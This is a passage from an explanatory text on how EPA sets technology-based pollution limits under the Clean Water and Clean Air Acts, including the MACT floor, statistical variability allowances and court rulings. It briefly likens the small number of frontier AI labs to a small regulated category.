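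EPA had a better answer for Borg-Warner, which said that its wastewater contained too much phenol to meet the limit. Four of the 23 plants in EPA's data had even higher phenol concentrations entering treatment, and none had exceeded the limit, which showed that the technology could handle high-phenol wastewater. EPA could not have made that comparison if it had relied on a single plant whose wastewater contained little phenol.

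The best plant may also look better than it is because EPA happened to sample it on good days. Borg-Warner complained that EPA had collected only two or three samples, over as many days, at three of those four plants. The court was satisfied because the fourth plant, with 15 samples over 19 days, had similar results.

Luck becomes a larger problem when a regulator picks the best performer out of many. Suppose that 20 plants all discharge an average of 30 milligrams per liter, but brief sampling measures each average with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The lowest of the 20 measurements will typically be about 21, even though the plants perform equally well. A variability factor allows for variation in a plant's discharges, but it does not correct for choosing a plant because of a lucky result. The regulator can reduce the error by averaging several good plants, or by sampling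 the apparent best plant again before setting the limit.

The requirement that BAT be economically achievable gives an industry some protection if the best plant would be ruinously expensive to copy. But that protection depends on EPA's cost estimate, which the Fifth Circuit requires to give only "a rough idea" of what the industry would have to spend. The missing pumping costs in the leachate rule show how much such an estimate can leave out. For some pollutants, the U.S. Code also lets EPA relax BAT for an individual owner who does as much as it can afford and still makes reasonable further progress.

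EPA can still require an expensive control that achieves little, as long as the industry can pay for it. Davis accepted that the costs of BAT may be far out of proportion to its benefits. Two industries that discharge the same pollutant could therefore face different limits simply because one has more money.

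## The top 12 percent: how the Clean Air Act sets its minimum

Under the Clean Water Act, EPA chooses which plants count as the best and how much weight to give cost. When Congress rewrote the rules for hazardous air pollutants in 1990, it gave the agency less freedom by writing the benchmark into the statute as a formula. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Source Category* (1994) reports that members of Congress were frustrated with the slow progress on these pollutants and that many partly blamed EPA.

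EPA sets each limit under two paragraphs of section 7412 in the U.S. Code. Paragraph (d)(2) requires the "maximum degree of reduction in emissions" that EPA finds achievable after considering cost, energy use, and health and environmental effects unrelated to air quality. Plants might cut emissions by changing their processes or materials, sealing equipment, treating exhaust or training operators. EPA can also ban emissions entirely where that is achievable. Paragraph (d)(3) sets the MACT floor, the least strict limit EPA may choose. In practice, EPA calculates the floor first and then considers whether plants could reasonably cut emissions further.

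The D.C. Circuit noted in 2018 that the word "floor" can be confusing, because it refers to the rule's minimum strictness, while the limit is a cap on emissions. If the floor is 6 grams per ton of product, EPA may set the limit at 6 or 4, but not at 8.

### From a ranking to a floor

For existing sources, the floor is the "average emission limitation achieved by the best performing 12 percent" of the sources in a category or subcategory. EPA counts only sources for which it has emissions information, and it leaves out some that reached very low emissions only recently.

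*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology* (Cole, 2011) describes how this worked for power plants that burn coal or oil. EPA surveyed their owners in 2010, removed 14 results that looked like errors, and divided the generating units into seven subcategories. Within each subcategory, it ranked the units from lowest to highest emissions of each pollutant, so a unit could be among the best for mercury but not for acid gases. EPA then averaged the results of the top group and added an allowance for normal variation.

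The size of the top group depended on which units EPA counted. For most pollutants from coal, EPA took 12 percent of all 1,082 units, or 130. For mercury, it took 12 percent of the 388 units with mercury data, or 47, which was less than 5 percent of all units. Those 47 were a fair sample of the industry's top 12 percent if the 388 were typical, but if the 388 were cleaner than usual, the benchmark was more selective than the industry's top 12 percent.

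An earlier dispute over oil refineries shows how a survey can bias the standard based on it. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, an audit from the mid-1990s, reports that EPA sent its first questionnaire only to large companies because they had the most advanced controls. Small companies complained that EPA had ignored them, and the agency had to send a second questionnaire, which helped delay the rule.

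### What "average" can mean

Congress did not define "average," and in 1994 EPA had to decide what it meant. Most of the roughly 55 comment letters it received came from industry, which wanted the floor to be the level achieved by the worst performer in the top 12 percent. Environmental groups, labor unions, and state and local governments almost all wanted EPA to average the sources' results.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a category has 100 kilns, and the 12 cleanest emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10 and 14 grams of a pollutant per ton of product.

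| Reading of the rule | Floor (grams per ton) |
|---|---|
| Median of the 12, which is the 94th percentile of all 100 | 5 |
| Mean of the 12 | 6 |
| Mode, the most common result among the 12 | 8 |
| Worst of the 12, which is roughly the 88th percentile | 14 |

The median falls between the sixth and seventh cleanest kilns, so 94 of the 100 are dirtier than the six on its cleaner side.

EPA rejected industry's reading. It pointed out that for small categories Congress had asked for the average of the best five sources, when it could have named the fifth best. Representative Collins, who explained the provision to the House, and Senator Durenberger, in the Senate, had both described it as an average of the cleanest sources. Durenberger had also compared the new program to the Clean Water Act, under which EPA already averaged the best plants to set BPT.

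An EPA official later told the EPA Office of Inspector General that "average" had been an unexpected last-minute change. By this account, the Senate had wanted a cutoff at the best 10 percent and the House at the best 15, and they compromised on 12. A last-minute change is hard to reconcile with the 1994 notice, which shows that the House amendment of May 1990 already had the final wording, including "average", with different numbers, at least five months before Congress passed the law.

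EPA kept the option of using the mean, median, mode or another reasonable measure of the center of the data. In the kiln example, that lets the floor vary between 5 and 8 grams. Cole (2003) repeated this interpretation for power plants in *MACT Floor Analysis for Coal- and Oil-Fired Electric Utility Steam Generating Units*. NACAA (2012), the association of state and local air pollution agencies, treated the 94th percentile as the statutory requirement, but that is true only if "average" means the median.

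EPA's flexibility may be less secure now than in 1994, when the agency reasoned that Congress had implicitly left it to define the word. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute and must choose the best reading themselves.

The median can be more practical than the mean. The 1994 rule covered medium-sized storage tanks at chemical plants, and about 8 percent of the tanks had controls, such as a floating roof or a device that cut emissions by 90 percent. About two-thirds of the tanks in the top 12 percent therefore had controls. If each control cut emissions by 90 percent, the mean reduction would be 60 percent, which EPA said did not match any known technology. The median tank had controls, so EPA made those controls the floor. But if only 5 percent of the tanks had been controlled, the median tank would have had no controls.

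### When there are fewer than 30 sources

In a category or subcategory with fewer than 30 sources, EPA averages the best five. Twelve percent of a small category is often only one or two sources, so averaging five keeps the floor from depending too much on a single plant. It also makes the benchmark less selective as the category shrinks.

| Sources in the category | Sources that set the floor | Share of the category |
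|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 30 | 4 (3.6, rounded up) | 13% |
| 29 | 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

The table assumes that EPA has data on every source and rounds up, as it did for power plants.

Suppose six plants emit 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 30 grams per ton. EPA averages the best five, which sets the floor at 6 grams and excludes only the worst plant. If that plant closes, the floor stays at 6 grams but is now the average for the whole industry. The plants at 8 and 10 grams still have to improve, but an average plant already complies, and the two cleanest plants could emit more and still comply.

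Each plant has more influence over the floor when the average covers only five. If one plant cuts its emissions by 6 grams, the mean falls by 1.2 grams in a group of five and by half a gram in a group of 12. Several of the five may also belong to the same owner, since EPA counts sources rather than companies. When the EPA Office of Inspector General looked at the baker's yeast industry, it had 13 plants but about six owners.

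The change at 30 sources can produce odd results. Cole describes a subcategory of 36 units that burned low-grade coal near the mine. EPA had mercury data for only 11 of them, and 12 percent of 11 is 1.32, so it used two units to set the floor. Another subcategory had 11 units, which burned solid fuel made from oil, and EPA used the best five of the nine with data. EPA therefore used fewer units to set the floor for the larger subcategory. A third subcategory, plants that turn coal into gas before burning it, had only two units, and EPA used both.

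A small industry can also end up with no meaningful floor. If two of five plants have controls and three do not, both the median and the mode are "no control." The EPA Office of Inspector General found that this had not happened in the early rules, which mostly covered large industries with controls already in place. EPA officials thought it could easily happen in later rules. They could avoid it by using the mean, but the result might not match any real technology, as with the storage tanks.

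Collins originally proposed a more selective benchmark for small categories, which would have averaged the best three sources instead of the best five. In an industry with six plants, that would be half the plants rather than five-sixths. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI labs, so if each lab were one source, the Clean Air Act's rule would average all of them.

### The best similar source for new plants

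The floor for a new source is the emission control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source." In both invented examples, a new plant could emit no more than 2 grams per ton, before any allowance for variation. This floor depends on one source's results, so it does not become an industry average when there are few plants. For power plants, EPA used the best unit for which it had results from individual test runs, so a cleaner unit without that data could not set the floor.

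A new-source floor should be at least as strict as the floor for existing sources, because the best plant cannot emit more than the average of a group that includes it. Yet in some of EPA's boiler rules the new-source floor was looser, as NACAA complained. This can happen when EPA adds a large allowance for variation to the results of a single boiler.

New plants also generally have to meet the standard as soon as it takes effect, because a company can plan for the controls before it builds the plant. Existing plants get up to three years to comply.

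That reasoning fails if a regulator calls a finished plant "new." The D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned a $65 million boiler that the company started building in 2016. When the boiler was finished in 2019, it met the strictest standards in force. EPA proposed tighter standards in 2020 and treated the boiler as new because construction had begun after June 2010, when the agency proposed an earlier set. To comply, the company would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars on changes. The court ruled that the boiler was an existing source under the tighter standards because its construction had begun before EPA proposed them.

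### Why cost cannot loosen the floor

EPA can use cost to justify a looser BPT or BAT limit, but not a looser MACT floor. The D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001) that floors apply "without regard to" cost or the other factors in paragraph (d)(2). In 2026, EPA used a higher cost estimate to justify proposing weaker limits for power plant leachate, which it could not do with a MACT floor.

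Cole gives the usual justification for the floor, that the best sources have already achieved it in practice. This is good evidence that the controls work, but weaker evidence that every company can afford them. In the refinery dispute, large companies near cities had already installed better controls to meet earlier regulations. Small companies, mostly outside the cities, had not been required to install them and were least able to afford them. EPA estimated that its rule would put between zero and seven companies out of business, and the small companies said the real number would be higher. Under the formula, EPA could not loosen the floor to prevent those closures.

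EPA also needs a good reason to depart from the result of its own calculation. For industrial boilers, it used carbon monoxide as a stand-in for certain organic pollutants, because incomplete burning produces both. In 2013 EPA raised every calculated limit below 130 parts per million to 130, including a limit of 6 for one type of new coal-burning boiler. It argued that its data did not show the organic pollutants continuing to fall when carbon monoxide dropped below 130. The D.C. Circuit rejected the change in 2018 because EPA had not explained how the looser limits would reduce the organic pollutants as far as the Act requires.

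EPA still has some influence over the floor through the average it chooses, the data it uses and the way it divides an industry into subcategories. But it can't decide that a weaker standard is good enough, as it could when it weighed the costs and benefits of BPT. NACAA (2011) thought that most of EPA's proposed power plant limits protected public health, but still objected to some of the floor calculations, arguing that the statute does not give EPA broad discretion over floors.

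EPA officials told the EPA Office of Inspector General that having less discretion helped them, because fixed limits in the statute strengthened their position with industry. They preferred to keep the formula, despite its ambiguities, rather than ask Congress to change it. By March 1995 EPA had issued nine standards covering 20 of the 174 categories on its list. That was well short of the 45 categories due by November 1994, but the pace was much faster than before 1990. The formula was probably not the only reason, since lawsuits had also led to court-ordered deadlines, which one official said were very effective in getting decisions made.

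### Going beyond the floor

If EPA finds, after considering cost and the other factors, that plants can do better than the floor, the statute says it must set a stricter, beyond-the-floor standard. For existing plants, that standard need not match the best performer. In the kiln example, EPA could choose 4 grams per ton, which six of the 100 kilns already meet.

The storage tank rule shows how EPA makes this decision. EPA estimated that controls at the floor would cost $2.4 million a year and prevent 370 metric tons of emissions, or about $6,500 a ton. A stricter option would have cost another $4 million a year and prevented less than 100 more tons, or $48,000 for each additional ton. EPA decided that the extra reduction did not justify the extra cost and kept the floor as its standard.

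If bringing the same tanks up to the floor had cost $48,000 a ton, EPA would have had to require it. Floor controls in one industry may therefore be worse value than a beyond-the-floor option that EPA rejects in another. Congress accepted this to guarantee a minimum that did not depend on EPA's view of what was worth the money.

### Residual risk: checking whether the standard is safe

Nothing in the floor calculation measures harm. If every kiln meets a limit of 6 grams per ton, the danger to its neighbors still depends on how toxic the pollutant is, how much each kiln produces and how close people live. Congress left that danger to the second stage, the residual risk review in paragraph (f)(2), which EPA must complete within eight years of issuing a MACT standard. (A separate review every eight years covers improvements in technology.)

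For known, probable and possible human carcinogens, the U.S. Code requires EPA to issue standards under this second stage unless the MACT standard has cut the added lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person to less than one in a million. The new standards do not necessarily have to reduce the risk to that level. The statute preserves an approach that EPA published in 1989, under which it generally treats a risk of up to about 100 in a million for the most exposed person as acceptable. EPA then considers how much further to reduce the risk to provide an ample margin of safety, and can take cost into account at that point.

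The statute gives no such number for illnesses other than cancer. It also requires EPA to prevent serious and widespread environmental damage, but lets the agency consider cost when it does so.

EPA can also relax the rules based on evidence about harm. It may remove a whole category from its list if no source in it exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, and if the category's emissions meet separate tests for other damage to health and the environment. When a pollutant has an established threshold below which it does no harm, EPA may consider this threshold when setting the MACT standard. In the power plant rule, NACAA supported EPA's refusal to use this option where the science was too limited to establish a safe level. The technology-based limit therefore stayed in place when evidence about harm was lacking, whereas before 1990 a lack of evidence had often meant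 no limit at all.

The safety review can still come late. Existing plants may have three years to meet the MACT standard, and EPA may take another five to finish assessing the remaining risk. A stricter limit applies to existing plants after 90 days, but EPA can give a plant up to two years if the plant needs that time to install controls and protects people from imminent danger in the meantime. People who live near a plant could therefore wait ten years for protection from a risk that existed when EPA issued the first standard.

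## What it means to have achieved a level

Under the Clean Air Act, a MACT standard requires the greatest reduction that EPA finds "achievable," while its floor depends on what the best plants have "achieved." In several rules around 2000, EPA treated the two words as nearly the same, so that no floor would require more than other plants with suitable equipment could manage. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach in cases on hazardous waste burners in 2001 and brick kilns in 2007. In a 2000 case on cement plants, it had already decided whether low emissions count if a plant did not intend them, and whether EPA may leave out a pollutant that nobody controls.

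EPA had a practical reason for treating the two words alike. The agency usually calculates floors from short tests, but a plant has to meet its limit every day and in all operating conditions. A floor therefore needs some allowance for variation, as the water limits do. Much of the litigation was about how EPA could calculate that allowance without abandoning the benchmark.

### Why some plants cannot reach the floor

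The D.C. Circuit's *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001) concerned incinerators and kilns that handled about 80 percent of the hazardous waste burned in the United States. For each pollutant, EPA began with the cleanest 12 percent of existing sources and identified the main control that the better half of them used. The control was usually a device, but for some pollutants it was a limit on how fast operators fed waste into the fire. EPA then set the floor at the worst emissions from any source that used the same control properly, including sources outside the cleanest 12 percent.

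In the last section's example of 100 kilns, the 12 cleanest averaged 6 grams of pollutant per ton of product. Suppose the six cleanest kilns use fabric filters, and so do 24 others, the worst of which emits 20 grams. EPA's method would have set the floor at 20 grams, which is looser than the 14 grams emitted by the worst kiln in the top 12. Industry had asked EPA in 1994 to use the worst result in the top 12 as the benchmark, and EPA had refused.

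EPA argued that every source using the chosen control had to be able to achieve the floor. The court replied that the statute ties the floor to what the best performers actually achieve. A level that every source using the control can meet might match the best performers' results, but EPA could not assume that it did.

EPA took a different approach with large tunnel brick kilns, which fire bricks continuously. Most kilns with controls used dry lime adsorbers, but some had wet scrubbers or systems that combined lime with fabric filters, and EPA considered these the best controls. The median kiln in the top 12 percent had one of them, so in 2002 EPA proposed a floor based on these better controls. Brick makers objected that some kilns had no sewer to take a wet scrubber's wastewater, and that the other systems would interfere with production. EPA then removed every kiln with the better controls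 from its ranking and based the floor on dry lime adsorbers.

EPA said it could reasonably count a kiln as "best performing" only if other kilns could copy that kiln's controls. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit held that this was the same argument it had rejected in 2001, restated as a definition. The court struck down the whole rule and told EPA to take any disagreement with the statute to Congress.

Judge Williams agreed with the result but pointed out a paradox. Congress seems to have assumed that a standard based on what plants could achieve would be stricter than one based on what some had already achieved. But for a kiln with no sewer, the floor may be stricter than any standard that considered the kiln's costs. Williams thought EPA could reduce the problem by putting such kilns in their own subcategory, within reason, although he accepted that some plants might still be unable to comply.

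The strict reading protected the benchmark but did not reduce emissions quickly. EPA issued its replacement rule for brick kilns in 2015, after the Sierra Club sued to force it to act. For eight years after the court's decision, the kilns had no national limits under this program.

### Using the worst plant to predict the best

EPA also defended its method as a way to allow for variation. Friedland (2002), in *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor*, explains EPA's theory that the highest emissions from any source with a given control showed what all sources with that control could consistently achieve, given normal variation. By this reasoning, if two kilns have the same filter, the dirtier kiln's emissions show how high the cleaner one's might rise.

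This works only if the kilns differ by chance. One kiln might emit between 2 and 4 grams over a year, while another with the same filter emits between 12 and 20 because its fuel is dirtier or its owner neglects maintenance. The 20-gram result is no evidence of how much the cleaner kiln emits on a bad day. In 2001 the court found this gap in EPA's data, which showed wide differences between sources with the same control but did not show that the best sources ever emitted nearly as much as the worst.

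The court gave EPA some discretion in estimating what the best performers achieve. In 1999 it had allowed the agency to estimate how the best unit would perform "under the worst reasonably foreseeable circumstances." In 2004 it upheld a limit that EPA had based on the worst performers, because data showed that the limit was also a reasonable estimate for the top performers. For brick kilns, EPA relied on a range of results from a single kiln with a dry lime adsorber. Those results showed that one kiln's emissions vary, but they did not link the best kilns' performance to that of the worst, so this part of the method failed too.

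### Clean clay and other good luck

Some brick kilns emit less because the clay near them contains fewer pollutants. Clay is too heavy to haul long distances, so a kiln next to a dirtier deposit can't easily switch. EPA argued that a plant "achieves" a reduction only through deliberate steps, and that cleaner clay was "happenstance." It also said it lacked the data to work out how much difference the clay made.

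The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. It had already held in the cement case that the statute does not require a plant's low emissions to be intentional. As for the missing data, EPA needed to separate the effect of clay from that of equipment only because it had chosen to base the floor on equipment. If it ranked kilns by their actual emissions, the results would already reflect clay, fuel, design and operator skill.

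That is the simplest way to apply the words of the statute, and it spares EPA from judging why a plant does well. But it makes the floor weaker evidence of what other plants can do. A plant's low result is evidence that others could match it if it comes from a good filter they could buy, but may be of no use to a plant 500 miles away if it comes from good local clay.

The issue came up again in the D.C. Circuit's *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016), which dealt with boilers and waste incinerators. Owners of small, remote incinerators, which burn waste in batches, argued that the "best" units seemed best only because they were burning cleaner garbage on the day of the test. The court replied that the owners had offered no evidence that other units could not meet the limits.

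A company can create a benchmark by answering a request for information. To provide data that EPA wanted, Kohler, which makes toilets and sinks, turned on a scrubber it had taken out of service at a kiln in South Carolina. EPA then counted that kiln among the best five performers. In July 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected Kohler's challenge to the way EPA had set the limits.

### When nobody controls a pollutant

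In the 1990s EPA officials expected that some industries would have no meaningful floor because too few of their plants had controls. *National Lime Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency* largely ruled this out. EPA had set no limits on cement plants' emissions of hydrogen chloride, mercury and total hydrocarbons, reasoning that if even the best plants used no technology against these pollutants, "no control" was a fair estimate of the best performance. Judges Ginsburg and Tatel held that the failure to set standards contradicted the plain language of the Act. EPA must set a standard for each listed pollutant that an industry emits, whether or not anyone has installed equipment to reduce it.

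EPA nevertheless proposed "no emissions reductions" as the floor for existing small brick kilns and for kilns that fire bricks in batches. The court struck this down in 2007 for the same reason.

Plants without controls still emit different amounts, so EPA can rank them and average the cleanest. If only deliberate reductions counted, an industry in which nobody had tried to cut emissions would have nothing to average and would be exempt from the floor. Because the court ruled that low emissions count even when they result from luck, the dirtiest plants at least have to match the cleaner ones. The resulting limit may still be weak, since even the best plants in an uncontrolled industry may emit far more than they would with available equipment. To require that equipment, EPA has to go beyond the floor and consider the cost.

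### When a required practice can replace a number

The Clean Air Act lets EPA replace a numerical limit with a required practice, known as a work practice standard, only if such a limit is "not feasible." The statute restricts this to cases where the plant cannot lawfully or practically send the pollutant through a stack or other outlet built to capture or release it, or where technological and economic limitations make measurement impracticable.

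EPA required many ceramics kilns to burn clean fuels instead of setting an emissions limit for them. The requirement would have changed nothing, because the kilns already burned clean fuels. EPA said it had no data from which to calculate a limit, but the court responded in 2007 that a lack of measurements did not show that the emissions couldn't be measured.

The D.C. Circuit took the same view of missing data in 2016. EPA had set no limits for cyclonic burn barrels, a type of small waste burner, saying it knew too little about them. The court pointed out that Congress had given EPA the power to make owners test their equipment and report the results.

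Industrial boilers gave EPA a better reason to use work practices. Starting or stopping a boiler can take hours, and conditions inside keep changing during that time, while the standard tests generally assume steady operation. EPA therefore told operators what to do during startup and shutdown instead of setting a numeric limit. Such practices must still reflect the best performers. In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit, which called work practices a "Plan B," upheld the boiler requirements because they reasonably approximated what the best boilers could achieve.

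Breakdowns are harder to cover with a required practice or a numerical limit, since they range from a minor mechanical fault to an explosion. EPA once exempted plants during breakdowns and later offered them a legal defense against penalties, but the court rejected both policies. In 2016 the court accepted a third policy, under which the ordinary limits still apply and EPA decides case by case whether to take action. The judges reasoned that the "best controlled" source is unlikely to be one that has just broken down, so EPA did not have to loosen the floor to allow for breakdowns.

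### The upper prediction limit

Once EPA could no longer base its allowance for variation on the worst plants, it had to base it on the best plants' own results, which are usually sparse. In a typical stack test, a crew measures emissions in three runs of one to four hours each, all within a few days. EPA uses a formula called the upper prediction limit to estimate how high the average of another three-run test might be.

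The formula starts with the average of the past runs and adds an allowance for two kinds of uncertainty. The past average may differ from the plant's true average, and the next test may fall above or below the true average. If the results vary with standard deviation *s*, the variance of an average of *n* past runs is *s*²/*n*, and that of an average of *m* future runs is *s*²/*m*. EPA adds the two, takes the square root and multiplies by a factor from the *t* distribution, a statistical table that gives larger values when there are fewer data. For results that follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, this gives:

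Upper prediction limit = mean + t(0.99, n − 1) × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

The 0.99 means EPA wants the next test to fall under the limit 99 times out of 100. Since a test usually has three runs, *m* is usually 3.

Suppose the top group of plants has 15 runs, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The *t* value is 2.62, and the limit is 2.0 + 2.62 × 0.379, or about 3.0. Suppose the single best plant has three runs, with results of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its emissions are lower and less variable than the group's. But because it has only three runs, the *t* value is 6.96, and the limit is 1.5 + 6.96 × 0.408, or about 4.3.

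A new plant, which is supposed to match the best, would therefore get a looser limit than the old plants. The limit would also be more than twice the highest result that the best plant recorded. More testing would fix most of this, even if the plant performed no better:

| Runs at the single best plant | *t* value | Allowance added to the mean of 1.5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.96 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
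| 6 | 3.36 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 2.62 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Choosing 99 percent also makes a large difference. At 95 percent, the limits for the top group and the single best plant would both be about 2.7.

### The state agencies' complaint

State air agencies complained of this result in EPA's boiler rules. NACAA (2012) found it in a majority of the subcategories that EPA proposed in December 2011. EPA had partly corrected the problem by tightening the new-boiler limit to the existing-boiler level in 24 subcategories. The agencies still objected because this treated the best boiler as no cleaner than the group's average. They also complained that in many subcategories nearly every existing boiler already met the proposed limit.

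They identified another problem with how EPA measured variation. The formula is meant to allow for changes in a plant's emissions over time, but EPA's calculation also included differences between plants. Suppose five perfectly steady plants emit 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, and each gets the same result in all three runs. If EPA puts the 15 results into the formula together, the limit is about 3.0, so all five plants comply without any improvement, even though none of them needs an allowance for variation over time.

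EPA made another allowance for pollutants measured near the lowest level a test could detect. If the calculated floor was less than three times the detection level, EPA raised it to that amount, because measurements near the detection level can be off by as much as 40 percent. NACAA objected that the upper prediction limit already covered measurement error, so EPA was counting it twice.

### What the courts accepted

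Sentelle (2013), in *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, reviewed the formula as applied to sewage sludge incinerators. For one type of incinerator, the formula had produced looser hydrogen chloride and sulfur dioxide floors for new units than for existing ones, and EPA had applied the existing-unit floors to new units instead. The court left the limits in force but told EPA to explain how a prediction about future tests could represent the average that the best units had achieved, and why that prediction would be accurate with so little data.

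EPA answered the question about averages in a 15-page memorandum, explaining that it could be 99 percent confident that the average source among the best performers achieved the limit over the long term. The D.C. Circuit accepted the formula in the 2016 boiler case. Environmental groups had produced charts in which the limit was higher than any test result from the best performers. The court replied that the charts covered sources whose emissions varied a great deal, and that the limit was often only slightly higher than the results.

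The memorandum's claim is true but weak. In the example of the top group, EPA could be very confident that the long-term average was below 3.0, because it was probably close to 2.0. Even with unlimited data, the formula would give about 2.8, because it allows for a bad result on a single test. That allowance is reasonable, since a plant whose limit equaled its average would fail about half its tests. But the formula estimates a level that a typical top performer will almost always meet, which is looser than the average the statute names. The court did not rule on the choice of 99 percent, which nobody had challenged, or on small data sets.

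In July 2018, the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's new rule for brick and ceramics kilns. EPA had applied the formula to as few as three data points, then checked whether each result looked reasonable. The court approved this approach in general because the environmental groups had not shown that the unadjusted results were unreasonable. But it sent back five floors for brick kilns that EPA had adjusted with little explanation. For two of them, EPA had discarded the data from the best kiln and used the second-best, which the court found hard to reconcile with a statute that bases floors on the best performers.

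EPA can therefore use the formula on a plant with only three runs, as long as it checks the result and explains any change. The 2016 and 2018 rulings relied partly on deference to EPA's reading of the Act, and courts no longer give that deference in new disputes.

### One plant for mercury, another for soot

Because EPA ranks plants separately for each pollutant, the floors for an industry may come from several different plants. Suppose three boilers have these emissions, in the same units:

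| Boiler | Soot | Carbon monoxide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Before any allowance for variation, a new boiler would have to meet boiler A's soot level of 1 and boiler B's carbon monoxide level of 2. None of the three boilers meets both limits. Industry groups argued in the 2016 case that the statute refers to the best source, which must be a real one, and that EPA had invented a "hypothetical composite." On their reading, EPA would pick the best boiler overall, perhaps boiler C, and use its results to set both limits.

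In at least two groups of boilers, no boiler had met all the floors at once. Of 28 small, remote incinerators, two met every limit for existing units and none met every limit for new ones.

The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's approach. It found that the statute does not specify how to identify the best source, and that Congress wanted the greatest achievable reduction in each pollutant. It also saw problems with ranking sources overall. If EPA added up each source's emissions, the top-ranked source might emit very little of one pollutant and a lot of another, which would make some limits strict and others lax for no good reason. If EPA gave more weight to the most dangerous pollutants, it would have to compare their risks, which Congress had adopted technology standards partly to avoid.

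The answer is convincing when a plant can combine the controls. A boiler owner can install one device for soot and another for acid gases, and EPA had found no technical reason the relevant systems would not work together. Senator Durenberger had said during the 1990 debate that if two technologies were incompatible, EPA should choose the one that was better for health and the environment as a whole. The court read this as an exception for incompatible technologies, and nobody had shown that the technologies in this case were incompatible.

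The answer is less convincing when the low emissions come from luck. One incinerator may have burned garbage that was low in sulfur while another burned garbage that was low in mercury, and no owner can buy a device that makes the next load low in both. Because the court lets EPA count lucky results and combine results from different plants, an industry could face a set of limits that no single plant has met and no known control would reach. The incinerator owners suggested that this had happened to them but did not prove it.

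EPA has less freedom to let plants choose among several definitions of the best. Its 2015 brick rule let kilns meet the mercury limit by pounds per hour, by the amount per ton of bricks or by the concentration in the exhaust. A small kiln may emit few pounds per hour because it makes few bricks, even if it emits a lot for each ton. In July 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck down these options because each kiln could pick the most favorable one and avoid the standard that the best kilns had set. EPA may use any reasonable measure to decide which kilns are best, but it has to hold every kiln in the group to the same measure.

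## Who is compared with whom, and who is excused

EPA must hold every kiln in a group to the same measure, but it has considerable freedom to decide which kilns belong together. That decision can change a plant's limit more than whether EPA uses an average or the single best performer. Some plants also escape the comparison, because they differ from the plants EPA studied or because the president has excused them.

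### How splitting a category changes the limit

The hazardous air pollutant section of the U.S. Code lets EPA "distinguish among classes, types, and sizes of sources" when it sets standards. EPA might separate large boilers from small ones, or continuous brick kilns from batch ones. Each subcategory then gets its own ranking and floor. Congress occasionally specified a subcategory itself. For styrene, a chemical used in fiberglass, EPA must normally treat boat builders as a separate subcategory.

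In the earlier example of 100 kilns, the 12 cleanest average 6 grams of pollutant per ton of product. Suppose all 12 are large and the small kilns are much dirtier. The six cleanest small kilns all fire continuously and emit 16, 18, 18, 20, 22 and 26 grams per ton. The five cleanest batch kilns emit 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 grams per ton.

| Group | Kilns in the group | Kilns that set the floor | Floor (grams per ton) |
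|---|---|---|---|
| All kilns | 100 | 12 | 6 |
| Large kilns | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Small kilns | 50 | 6 | 20 |
| Small continuous kilns | 30 | 4 | 18 |
| Small batch kilns | 20 | 5 | 40 |

If EPA ranks all 100 kilns together, a batch kiln has to get down to 6 grams. If EPA separates the kilns by size and then by process, the floor for batch kilns is 40 grams. Using the single best kiln instead of the average would lower the undivided floor only from 6 grams to 2. Requiring every batch kiln to match the best batch kiln would still set the limit at 30 grams, five times the average-based floor for the whole category.

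Splitting the category also makes the floor stricter for large kilns, which now have to get down to 3 grams. If every kiln emitted exactly its limit, the two splits would increase total pollution unless a large kiln made at least seven times as many bricks as a small one. Even if the total fell, people living near a batch kiln could be worse off.

Splitting plants into subcategories is reasonable when they differ in ways that affect which controls they can use. Judge Williams, for example, suggested a subcategory for brick kilns that have no sewer. But if EPA could group all the poorly controlled kilns together, they would only have to match the best kilns in that group. The statute lists class, type and size, but not the quality of a plant's controls or its owner's ability to pay. Anyone who objects to a grouping can't ask a court to review it until EPA issues the standards.

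### The boilers missing from the ranking

EPA's 2011 rule for large industrial boilers, as later amended, grouped many of the boilers by fuel. When EPA ranked the boilers to set emission limits, it left out some that burned a mixture of fuels, even though those boilers had to meet the limits. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could not exclude boilers it had placed in the group. The mistake invalidated 34 of the rule's 202 emission standards.

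The court at first struck down the 34 standards, but after a rehearing it left them in force while EPA revised them. It expected EPA to act promptly. The agency proposed replacements in 2020 and issued them in 2022.

Adding missing sources to a ranking can make a floor stricter or looser. A clean boiler that joins the top group lowers the group's average emissions, which makes the floor stricter. But if 25 very dirty kilns were added to the 100 in the example, the top 12 percent would grow from 12 kilns to 15, and the three extra kilns would raise the average. Adding dirty kilns can't loosen the floor for new sources, because the best kiln alone sets that floor.

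A benchmark based on the single best performer is more sensitive to which source EPA picks than one based on an average of the best. In its 2022 rule, EPA made the hydrogen chloride limit for certain new boilers 100 times stricter by choosing a different boiler as the best performer from the same data. Some other limits became looser, which environmental groups blamed on EPA's refusal to use newer data.

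### How long a plant stays new

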